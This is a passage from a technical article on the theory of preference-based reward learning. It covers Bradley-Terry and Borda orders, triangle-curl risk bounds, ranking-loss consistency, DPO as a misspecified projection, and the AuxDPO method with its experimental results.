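so raising both scores to 1 gives the lowest value in this range. Going further doesn't help. Raising A above 1 gains 0.1 per point on the pair with B but costs 0.45 per point on the pair with C, and raising B above 1 adds to the loss on both of its pairs. The minimiser is therefore $(1, 1, 0)$. With half credit for the tie, its ranking error is 0.333.

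### Why the logistic order is the Borda order

The Borda score of a response is its average win probability against the other responses. In the example, the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C, which rank the responses in the same order as the logistic scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits the general result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024). The result has a short derivation.

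Suppose each pair consists of two independent draws from one distribution over responses, in which response $j$ has probability $p_j$. Write $\eta_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ beats $j$, with $\eta_{ii} = \tfrac12$. At a minimum of the logistic risk, the derivative with respect to each score $s_i$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_j p_j\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j p_j\,\eta_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $i$, with a comparison of $i$ to itself counted as half a win. The left-hand side is $g(s_i)$, where $g(t) = \sum_j p_j\,\sigma(t - s_j)$ is the same increasing function for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. For the squared loss, the corresponding condition makes the fitted score a linear function of the Borda score.

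The derivation depends on how the dataset pairs responses. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fitting minimises a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so changing these frequencies can change the fit when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, the logistic fit would put A first if annotators compared A with B more than four times as often as each of the other pairs, even if nobody's preferences changed. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the fitted order respect pairwise majorities.

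Training on single responses instead of pairs leads to the same order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes training an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. With unlimited data and randomly drawn opponents, the probability that a response wins is its Borda score. In the example, the rewards would be about 0.20 for A, 0.85 for B and −1.10 for C. This method avoids the Bradley-Terry model but still reverses the majority preference between A and B.

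Whether B is a worse response than A is a question for social choice theory. Nearly everyone who dislikes A ranks B first, and most of the others rank B second. But the fit does not minimise ranking error.

### How much logistic risk the restriction adds

Wills and colleagues bound the excess logistic risk in terms of triangle-curl. Let $S$ be a class of scoring functions, and let $s^*(x,y)$ be the average log-odds of $y$ against a randomly drawn opponent. Write $\Delta_s$ for the score difference that $s$ assigns to a pair. Then

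$$\inf_{s \in S}\; \text{excess logistic risk} \;\le\; \frac18 \inf_{s \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*).$$

The first term is small when the class contains a good approximation to $s^*$, and a larger network can reduce it. The second depends only on the preferences and on how responses are sampled for the dataset.

The constant comes from two facts. The second derivative of the expected logistic loss on a pair is at most $\tfrac14$, so a score difference that misses the log-odds by $e$ adds at most $e^2/8$ to the loss. Among all score differences, those of $s^*$ have the smallest mean squared error from the log-odds, which is $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/3$. In the example, the curl of 2.94 splits evenly across the three pairs, so each score difference misses its log-odds by 0.98.

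A lower bound requires all preference probabilities, both true and predicted, to lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*) \;\le\; \inf_{s \in S}\; \text{excess logistic risk}.$$

Under these conditions, a nonzero triangle-curl keeps the logistic risk above its unrestricted minimum however large the network is.

The theorem requires independent draws, so some pairs drawn from A, B and C contain the same response twice. Three draws are all different two ninths of the time, which gives a triangle-curl of 1.93. Pairs of identical responses add no excess loss, so the excess logistic risk falls from 0.070 to 0.047. The theorem's upper bound on this risk is 0.080, and its lower bound, with $\delta$ just below 0.05, is only 0.0008. The lower bound is loose largely because the proof replaces $\delta(1-\delta)$ with the smaller $\delta^2$. Keeping the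 original factor raises the bound to 0.015. The published bounds are closer for the circular example with two-thirds majorities, where they are 0.018 and 0.040 and the true excess is 0.038.

Both bounds are on logistic risk. The upper bound also gives a bound on the ranking error through the square-root inequality, but the lower bound does not, and preferences with a positive triangle-curl may still be ranked perfectly.

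Their finite-sample theorem covers ReLU networks whose scores are clipped to the range from $-B$ to $B$. It assumes that $s^*$ is bounded by $B$ and satisfies a smoothness condition (Hölder continuity), and that training finds the lowest loss on $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess logistic risk is at most

$$C\,(L_0 N_0)^{-4h/d} + \frac{\mathcal{I}(f^*)}{24} + 8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}, \qquad M = \log(1+e^{2B}).$$

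The first term reflects the network's limited size. $L_0$ and $N_0$ set its depth and width, $d$ is the dimension of the input, and $h$, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of $s^*$. The third and fourth terms come from the finite sample. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. This complexity can grow with the network. If training stops short of the lowest loss, the shortfall adds another term.

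Only the triangle-curl term depends on neither network size nor sample size. The theorem is more useful for separating these sources of error than for predicting their size. With $B = 5$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100,000 comparisons, the last term alone is 0.086, which allows an excess ranking error of 0.41. With 100 input dimensions and $h = 1$, halving the first term requires multiplying $L_0 N_0$ by about 34 million.

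### Merging responses does not remove the problem

A reward model does not see responses directly. It scores an internal representation, and two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the excess logistic risk accordingly. Let $\tilde p$ be the average preference probability over all pairs that look alike to the model. Then

$$\text{excess logistic risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(u))\big].$$

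The first term, called embedding loss, comes from merging responses that annotators treat differently. The second, called agreement cost, comes from fitting single scores to the preferences that remain visible after merging. A richer representation reduces embedding loss but can increase agreement cost, because responses that were previously merged may form an inconsistent triangle.

The circular two-thirds preferences illustrate this. A coarse representation merges two of the three responses. The merged pair's average preference probability against the third response is one half, so the cycle disappears and the agreement cost is zero. A finer representation keeps all three responses separate, which makes the embedding loss zero instead. The total is 0.038 in both cases.

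The paper concludes that the best representation can be of intermediate richness. In its experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. If each representation contains the previous one and the score can be any function of the representation, adding features cannot raise the lowest possible population loss, because the score can still be computed without them. Any rise in the total must then come from finite data, imperfect fitting or an added restriction on the scores.

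The theory includes such a restriction. Its lower bound on agreement cost, which is also based on squared curl, covers only rewards whose predicted preferences are no stronger than the visible ones. The paper describes this restriction as mild, but it excludes the logistic fit to A, B and C, which predicts a 71 per cent preference for A over C when the true figure is 55 per cent.

### When the order survives

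A loss can still recover the right order without the Bradley-Terry model if the better response in each pair dominates the other. Response $i$ dominates response $k$ if $i$ beats $k$ more than half the time and does at least as well as $k$ against every other response. In the example, A does not dominate B, because B beats C 95 per cent of the time and A beats C only 55 per cent of the time.

Suppose that each pair consists of independent draws from one distribution, that every response can have any score, and that the risk has a finite minimiser. Take a differentiable convex loss with

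$$\Phi'(u) + \Phi'(-u) < 0 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Then a dominating response always has the higher score at the minimum.

To see this, let $G(\eta,u) = \eta\,\Phi'(u) - (1-\eta)\,\Phi'(-u)$, which is the slope of the expected loss on a pair. Differentiating the risk with respect to $s_i$, and then with respect to $s_k$, gives two conditions:

$$\sum_j p_j\,G(\eta_{ij},\, s_i - s_j) = 0, \qquad \sum_j p_j\,G(\eta_{kj},\, s_k - s_j) = 0.$$

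Convexity ensures that $G$ never falls as $u$ rises. The derivative of $G$ with respect to $\eta$ is $\Phi'(u) + \Phi'(-u)$, so the condition on the loss ensures that $G$ strictly falls as $\eta$ rises.

Now suppose $i$ dominates $k$ but $s_i \le s_k$. For each opponent $j$, we have $s_i - s_j \le s_k - s_j$ and $\eta_{ij} \ge \eta_{kj}$, so each term in the first sum is no larger than the corresponding term in the second. The $j = k$ term is strictly smaller, because $i$ beats $k$ head to head and so $\eta_{ik} > \tfrac12 = \eta_{kk}$. The first sum must then be smaller than the second, but both are zero. This is a contradiction, so $s_i > s_k$.

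The expression $\Phi'(u) + \Phi'(-u)$ is $-1$ for the logistic loss, $-4$ for the squared loss and $-(e^u + e^{-u})$ for the exponential loss, so all three preserve the order. Any differentiable convex loss that has a negative slope at zero and never increases also preserves it. A negative slope at zero is not enough by itself. The loss $e^u - 2u$ is convex with a slope of $-1$ at zero, so it is classification-calibrated, but it fails the condition when $|u|$ exceeds about 1.32.

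Because the hinge loss is not differentiable at 1, it can tie two responses when one is preferred, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent and, as the model then requires, A beats C 78 per cent. With equally frequent pairs, the hinge minimiser is again $(1, 1, 0)$. Raising A's score above 1 would reduce the loss on the pair with B by 0.20 per point but increase it on the pair with C by 0.22 per point. The earlier argument, adapted to one-sided slopes, shows that the hinge loss can tie a dominating response with the one it dominates but cannot reverse their order. The hinge loss has the best excess-risk bound for freely judged pairs, but here it ties A and B, while the logistic loss recovers the 60 per cent preference exactly.

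Dominance holds whenever each response has a latent reward and $\eta$ is a strictly increasing function of the reward difference, which covers many models besides Bradley-Terry. In the Thurstone model, for instance, that function is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second 84 per cent of the time, as the second does the third, and the first beats the third 98 per cent of the time. The curl is about −0.42, so giving each response a single score cannot reproduce all the log-odds, but minimising the logistic loss still ranks the responses correctly.

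Sun and colleagues similarly assume that annotators pick the better response more reliably when the reward gap is larger. They argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which is enough for choosing the best of several samples but not for setting the strength of a KL-penalised policy. Their guarantee assumes a model that already agrees with the noisy labels more than 85 per cent of the time. In their illustration with normally distributed rewards, annotators pick the better response between 67 and 84 per cent of the time. No model can agree with the labels more often than that, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the cases they list.

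The derivation above avoids this requirement but needs unrestricted scores, because it changes one response's score while holding the others fixed. A network with shared weights may be unable to do that.

### Older impossibility results for ranking

Research on search engines reached pessimistic conclusions about convex surrogates well before preference-based fine-tuning. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010) that many common ranking losses are inconsistent, even with little noise. They extended these results in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013).

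In their setting, each observation is a query with a graph whose weighted edges record preferences between pairs of results. The target loss is the total weight of the edges that the scores order wrongly. Finding the scores with the lowest expected loss is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no surrogate that computers can minimise efficiently is consistent for all such preferences. This argument concerns arbitrary preferences, including cycles, over any number of items. With only three responses, one could try all six orders.

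A second result does not depend on computational difficulty. Duchi and colleagues define the net weight of $i$ over $j$ as the expected weight in favour of $i$ minus the expected weight in favour of $j$. Their low-noise condition requires that if $i$ is ahead of $j$ and $j$ is ahead of $k$, the net weight of $i$ over $k$ is at least the sum of the other two net weights. They prove that even under this condition, no surrogate that sums a convex function of score differences, with edge-dependent weights, is consistent. Adding margins that depend on the edge weights doesn't restore consistency.

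This is compatible with the order-preservation result because the two make different assumptions about how often each pair is compared. Suppose the dataset compares A with B once, B with C once and A with C ten times, with A winning 55 per cent against B, B winning 95 per cent against C, and A winning 60 per cent against C. The net weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 2.0, so the low-noise condition holds, but the logistic fit gives A, B and C scores of about $(0.49, 1.10, 0)$, which ranks B first. If all pairs were equally frequent, the low-noise condition would imply dominance, and the logistic, squared and exponential losses would all preserve the order.

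Duchi and colleagues recommend aggregating many people's preferences for the same query before fitting scores, because consistent convex surrogates exist for some targets when preference information is complete. This is difficult when most pairs in a fine-tuning dataset have only one label.

Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, rule out a wider class of surrogates, all convex functions of the scores. Their targets include two standard measures of search quality. Average Precision rewards placing relevant results near the top, and Expected Reciprocal Rank models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory result. Neither is the pairwise ranking error that DPO or a reward model approximates. Calauzènes and colleagues also allow arbitrary dependence between the relevance of different results.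 Duchi and colleagues show that if relevance is independent, a consistent convex surrogate exists for Expected Reciprocal Rank.

A non-convex loss can restore the majority order. In the A, B, C example, the expected sigmoid loss approaches its lowest possible value, 0.317, as the scores move apart in the order A, B, C. But non-convex losses can trap gradient descent in local minima. Usunier and Calauzènes prove in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that for ranking targets on which regression is inconsistent, every consistent surrogate has such minima for some data distributions.

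### When the data fit the Bradley-Terry model

All these difficulties disappear for the logistic loss if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and scores are unrestricted, because the exact log-odds are then attainable, whatever the comparison frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues characterise this case in terms of the dataset. Let $P(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a random comparison has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. The preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

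$$P(x,y,y')\,h(x,y') = P(x,y',y)\,h(x,y)$$

for every pair that the dataset compares. The odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are then the ratio of their two values of $h$, and the score is $\log h$.

One way to guarantee this is to draw winners and losers independently. If a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model independently writes every rejected one, the score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. A response that the strong model is four times as likely as the weak model to write has a score of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Developers can do this when generating synthetic comparisons, but the score then reflects which model tends to write a response rather than what a human annotator would think of it. Conversely, for any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, some distribution with independent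 winners and losers has the same preference probabilities.

The condition covers only pairs that occur, so it is easy to satisfy and hard to test. Sun and colleagues note that reward-modelling datasets often contain $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, so that each response appears once. Such a dataset has no triangles, and some set of single scores fits the preference probabilities on all its pairs, whatever annotators think of the pairs it leaves out. To detect curl directly, developers would need all three comparisons among three responses to the same prompt, from enough annotators to estimate each probability. Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator for triangle-curl to future work.

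## What changes when the model cannot express the true reward?

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every response can have any score, minimising the logistic loss recovers the exact log-odds. But a DPO policy's scores come from a language model's weights, and changing one weight shifts the probabilities of many responses together, so the policy may be unable to express some rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that minimising the DPO loss can then produce a policy worse than the starting one, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

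The original derivation of DPO avoids the problem by assuming a tabular policy, which can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. The formula that turns a policy into its reward depends on that assumption.

### DPO as a projection

Let $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can produce, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times the dataset compares responses $i$ and $j$. If the true reward $r^*$ generates the preferences, the DPO minimiser has the implicit reward

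$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}^\beta} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(r^*_i - r^*_j)\,\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

with the sum also running over prompts. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the nearest reward that the policy can express, where a pair counts for more the more often annotators compared it. If the policy can express $r^*$, the distance is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they can decide the result. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for preferences that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Here the preferences do fit it, and the policy class causes the mismatch.

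### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three responses. The middle response has reward 1, the best has reward 2 and the worst has reward 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the middle, best and worst responses probabilities proportional to

$$(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1).$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

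Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $(t, -t, 0)$ with $t = \beta\theta$. The worst response's reward is always halfway between the other two, so the policy cannot reproduce the true order. If it ranks either the best or the second-best response first, it must rank the other last.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the middle response to the worst 73 per cent of the time, the best to the middle 73 per cent, and the best to the worst 88 per cent. The first of these preferences pulls $\theta$ up and the other two pull it down. To see which side wins, take the slope of the DPO loss at $t = 0$. Each pair contributes its count, times $2\eta - 1$, times the rate at which its score difference changes with $t$. The minimising $\theta$ is positive exactly when

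$$0.462\, n_{\text{middle, worst}} \;>\; 0.924\, n_{\text{best, middle}} + 0.762\, n_{\text{best, worst}}.$$

The best-middle pair has double weight because its score difference changes by 2 for each unit of $t$. If the dataset compares the middle response with the worst 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, the left side is 23.1 and the right side is 8.4, so $\theta$ rises. With the other pairs still at 5, the sign would change at about 18 middle-worst comparisons. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the left side is 4.6 and the right side is 16.9, so $\theta$ falls.

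| Pair | True preference | DPO fit, 50 middle-worst comparisons and 5 of each other pair | DPO fit, 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over worst | 73% | 60% | 40% |
| Best over middle | 73% | 31% | 70% |
| Best over worst | 88% | 40% | 60% |

With the uneven counts, DPO ends at $\theta = 0.40$ and gives the middle response a probability of 0.47, the best 0.21 and the worst 0.32. The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.90. With equal counts, DPO ends at $\theta = -0.43$ and the average reward rises to 1.17.

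These published figures are for $\beta = 1$. With the uneven counts, $\theta$ is $0.40/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the reversal more extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best response would have a probability of about 0.03 per cent.

Changing the loss does not help. IPO ends at $\theta = 0.10$ with the uneven counts and at $-0.10$ with equal ones, giving average rewards of 0.97 and 1.03 respectively. DPOP, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to keep up the probability of preferred responses, also ends at 0.10 with the uneven counts. DPO and IPO give $\theta$ the same sign because, for any differentiable convex loss with a negative slope at zero, the slope of the risk at $t = 0$ is the same sum multiplied by $\Phi'(0)$. The choice of loss therefore affects how far $\theta$ moves but not its direction.

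### Lower reward with a lower ranking error

DPO does well here on ranking error over the dataset. A positive $\theta$ ranks the frequent pair correctly and the two rare pairs incorrectly, for a ranking error of 0.36. A negative $\theta$ does the reverse, for an error of 0.64. The policy can produce only these two orders, and DPO selects the better one. The average reward still falls because it depends on how often the policy produces each response, not on how often annotators compared it.

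With other counts, the DPO loss and the ranking error have different minimisers in the limited class. The ranking error does not double the weight of the best-middle pair, so it is lower for a positive $\theta$ once the middle-worst pair has more than about 13 comparisons. Between 13 and 18, minimising the DPO loss still gives a negative $\theta$. At 15, for example, the DPO policy has a ranking error of 0.52, although 0.48 is possible. Minimising a classification-calibrated loss within a restricted class can therefore miss the lowest ranking error in that class, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In this example, the DPO policy happens to have a higher average reward than the policy with the lowest ranking error.

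### Two-stage RLHF in the same setting

If the reward model in two-stage RLHF is flexible enough to learn $r^*$ exactly, the comparison counts have no further influence. Reinforcement learning then maximises the KL-penalised reward over the available policies. The reference policy is one of these and has no KL penalty, so the best policy's average reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

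In the example, the exact optimum at $\beta = 1$ is about $\theta = -1.0$, with an average reward of 1.42. The policy still has to rank the middle response below the worst, but it produces the best response two thirds of the time.

This advantage depends on the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can perform best, depending on which model class is too limited. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can outperform the other two when the reward and policy classes have the same structure but don't contain the true reward or the optimal policy.

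### The local linear approximation

To extend the analysis beyond one example, Gopalan and colleagues replace the curved set of implicit rewards with a flat one. Near the reference parameters $\theta_0$,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\approx\; \beta\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large. The annotators' log-odds set the size that the implicit rewards must reach, and this size does not depend on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is larger, a smaller change in the weights produces rewards of this size, so the change shrinks like $1/\beta$. The error in the implicit reward is at most $\beta L/2$ times the squared size of that change, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the log-probabilities, so the error also shrinks like $1/\beta$.

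The same approximation gives RLHF a simple solution:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The expectation, taken over prompts and the reference policy's responses, is the gradient of the average reward. $F^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each change in the weights alters the policy's distribution. The whole expression is a natural gradient step, which measures distance by the change in the policy rather than in the weights.

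In the example, the gradient is $(1 - 2)/3 = -\tfrac13$ and the Fisher information is $\tfrac23$, so the formula gives $\theta = -0.5/\beta$. How good this is depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Linear approximation | Exact RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −5 | about −20 |

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default in the original DPO experiments. The projection result holds for every $\beta$, but conclusions that rest on the linear approximation are less secure at $\beta = 0.1$. The curvature bound $L$ may also be large for long responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

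### Where the comparisons come from

The linear RLHF solution is itself a projection, the least-squares fit to the true reward with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. DPO instead weights each pair by its count in the dataset. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, the two fits nearly coincide for small reward differences. This is because each KL term is then about one eighth of the squared error in the score difference, and averaging that squared error over independent pairs gives twice the variance of the score error under the reference policy.

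This makes the uneven dataset look like a special case. Independent draws from the uniform reference policy would compare the three different pairs equally often, and with equal counts DPO gives $-0.43$, close to the linear solution of $-0.5$.

However, DPO can also lower the average reward when the counts are equal. Suppose the reference policy has $\theta = 2$, which gives the middle, best and worst responses probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. With equal counts, DPO again lowers $\theta$ by 0.43. Most of the probability that the middle response loses goes to the worst one, so the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If the pairs were instead sampled from this reference policy, about 87 per cent of those with two different responses would contain the middle and worst ones. DPO would then raise $\theta$, and the average reward would rise to 0.93.

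Sampling from the reference policy therefore offers some protection, although large reward differences can weaken it. Developers who train on a public dataset lack this protection, because other models usually wrote the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how sampling affects an unrestricted policy, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It finds that DPO's optimum is unique but, unlike IPO's, usually has no closed form.

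### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that aims for the RLHF solution without training a reward model. It adds an offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \delta(x,y) - \delta(x,y')\big),$$

where $y$ is the preferred response. Without a constraint, the offsets could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

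$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

This is the expectation in the linear RLHF formula with $\delta$ in place of the reward. Adding an offset that satisfies this condition to the reward does not change the linear RLHF solution. Such offsets can account for the part of $r^*$ that the policy cannot express, and $\theta$ must account for the rest.

In the example, the constraint makes the middle and best responses share one offset, because the policy can only trade one of them against the other. If this offset exceeds that of the worst response by 1.5 and $t = -0.5$, the combined score differences match those of the true reward, which are $-1$ for middle minus best, 1 for middle minus worst and 2 for best minus worst. This calculation doesn't use the comparison counts, so AuxDPO ends at $\theta = -0.5$ with either dataset, for an average reward of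 1.20. It avoids the reversal, but at $\beta = 1$ it goes only half as far as the exact RLHF optimum.

A dataset of $n$ pairs has $2n$ offsets, which developers discard after training. Developers can enforce the constraint exactly for small models. For large ones, the implementation penalises violations within each batch. It also adds a small term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero.

The language-model experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, with DPO, IPO and DPOP as baselines. RewardBench v2 supplies preferred and rejected responses directly. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, the correct answer was the preferred response and a wrong one was the rejected response. Each model was either trained on 80 per cent of the benchmark and tested on the rest, or trained on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and tested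 on the benchmark. Accuracy is how often the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one, and the table shows its percentage change from the base model.

| Model | Benchmark | Trained on benchmark: DPO | AuxDPO | Trained on UltraFeedback: DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench v2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
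| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench v2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench v2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, usually by more when the training and test data came from different sources. It did not always beat the other baselines. For example, IPO gained 14.6 per cent with Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

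A second test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated to MMLU-Pro questions. The base model got 25.4 per cent right. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1 per cent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO, 32.6 with DPOP and 39.3 with AuxDPO. The DPO-trained model did worse than the base model in several subjects, including law and history.

These gains are substantial, but the experiments do not compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, so they cannot show whether it moves the policy towards the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs used for the 8B model, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

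### How much of this applies to large models

A language model has billions of parameters, but in a 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan argues that this is still too few to express every reward function, because a reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt. This proves that the model cannot express some rewards, but not that the annotators' reward is one of them, or that the nearest expressible reward is far from it.

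Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take the opposite view. They treat the policy's limited expressiveness as an error term, which they expect to be small for overparameterised networks but do not measure. They attribute DPO's weakness to the reference policy, which may favour a rejected response so strongly that even the RLHF optimum produces it more often than the preferred one. That outcome is a real concern, but it is a separate problem from the projection, because DPO and RLHF share this optimum when the policy is unrestricted and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

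The number of training responses also matters. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, or at most 680,000 responses, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 times as many parameters. If the gradients of the log-probabilities at these responses are linearly independent, then in the linear approximation, any set of implicit rewards on them can be produced by some change of weights. Unlike the pairs in the example, the training pairs would then not compete for the same parameter. The limits of the policy class could still affect how the model generalises to other responses, and a short training run may use much less of the model's flexibility than the parameter count suggests.

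This is also a problem for the explanation of AuxDPO. If the gradients are independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The large-model implementation keeps the offsets away from zero, so its gains may have another cause. For instance, an offset that accounts for part of a label lets the policy move less to fit that comparison, which could act as regularisation.

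Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is closer to the example than full fine-tuning because it trains fewer parameters. It freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains the product of two thin matrices beside each one. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of about a million. That is still more than the roughly 3,000 responses in the RewardBench v2 training split.

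Evidence is mixed on whether low rank seriously restricts the model. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that the weight changes from full fine-tuning need 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to explain 90 per cent of their variance. In the same work, adapters of rank 16 and 64 on Llama-2-7B did worse than full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in RLHF and other reinforcement learning, sometimes at very low rank. Two-stage RLHF is the method that should cope with a limited policy class, however, so its success with LoRA is weak evidence about DPO.

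Gopalan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They varied the number of trainable parameters in DPO and AuxDPO, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They trained between a quarter and all of the transformer blocks, only the last block, or a rank-4 adapter in the last block. Accuracy generally rose with the trainable share but gained little beyond 75 per cent, and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in the two smallest settings. This fits the theory, although the offsets could produce the same pattern by acting as a regulariser. Wills and colleagues describe this analysis as complementary to their own, since extra capacity does not reduce triangle-curl.

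## Is the DPO loss inconsistent for neural networks?

When a policy class cannot express the true reward, even the exact DPO minimiser can rank pairs wrongly. Mohri and Zhong prove a different result about restricted classes, that a model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest DPO loss in its class and still get every comparison wrong. They conclude that the loss is inconsistent for neural networks and needs a margin.

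The theorem is correct, but it applies only to classes of models in which no model can separate certain pairs of responses by more than a tiny amount. Fine-tuned language models probably do not form such a class, and some of the positive results in the same paper assume that they do not.

### The theorem and its proof

For a given pair, let $\kappa$ be the largest score difference that any function in the class $H$ can produce:

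$$\kappa(x,y,y') = \sup_{s \in H} |s(x,y) - s(x,y')|.$$

Call this the reach of the class on that pair. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- $H$ is regular. For every pair and either label, some function in $H$ predicts that label.
- $H$ is equicontinuous. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a pair on which the reach is below $\varepsilon$.
- $H$ contains the zero function, which gives every response the same score. For DPO this is the reference policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero.

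Under these assumptions, suppose an $H$-consistency bound holds for every function in $H$ and every distribution of comparisons, with $\Gamma$ non-decreasing and continuous at zero. Then $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for every $t \ge 0$, so the bound is vacuous.

The proof uses a small $\varepsilon$ and a pair on which the reach is below $\varepsilon$. The population consists of this pair alone, and annotators always prefer $y'$, so $w = -1$.

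1. Because $H$ is regular, some function in it ranks $y'$ first. The lowest ranking error in the class is therefore 0.
2. The zero function ties the two responses. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a prediction for $y$, so its ranking error is 1.
3. The surrogate loss of the zero function is $\Phi(0)$. Every function in $H$ has $wu < \varepsilon$, and $\Phi$ never increases, so no function in $H$ has a loss below $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. The excess surrogate risk of the zero function is at most $\Phi(0) - \Phi(\varepsilon)$.
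4. With only one pair in the population, choosing a function for each pair gives no extra freedom. Both minimizability gaps are zero.
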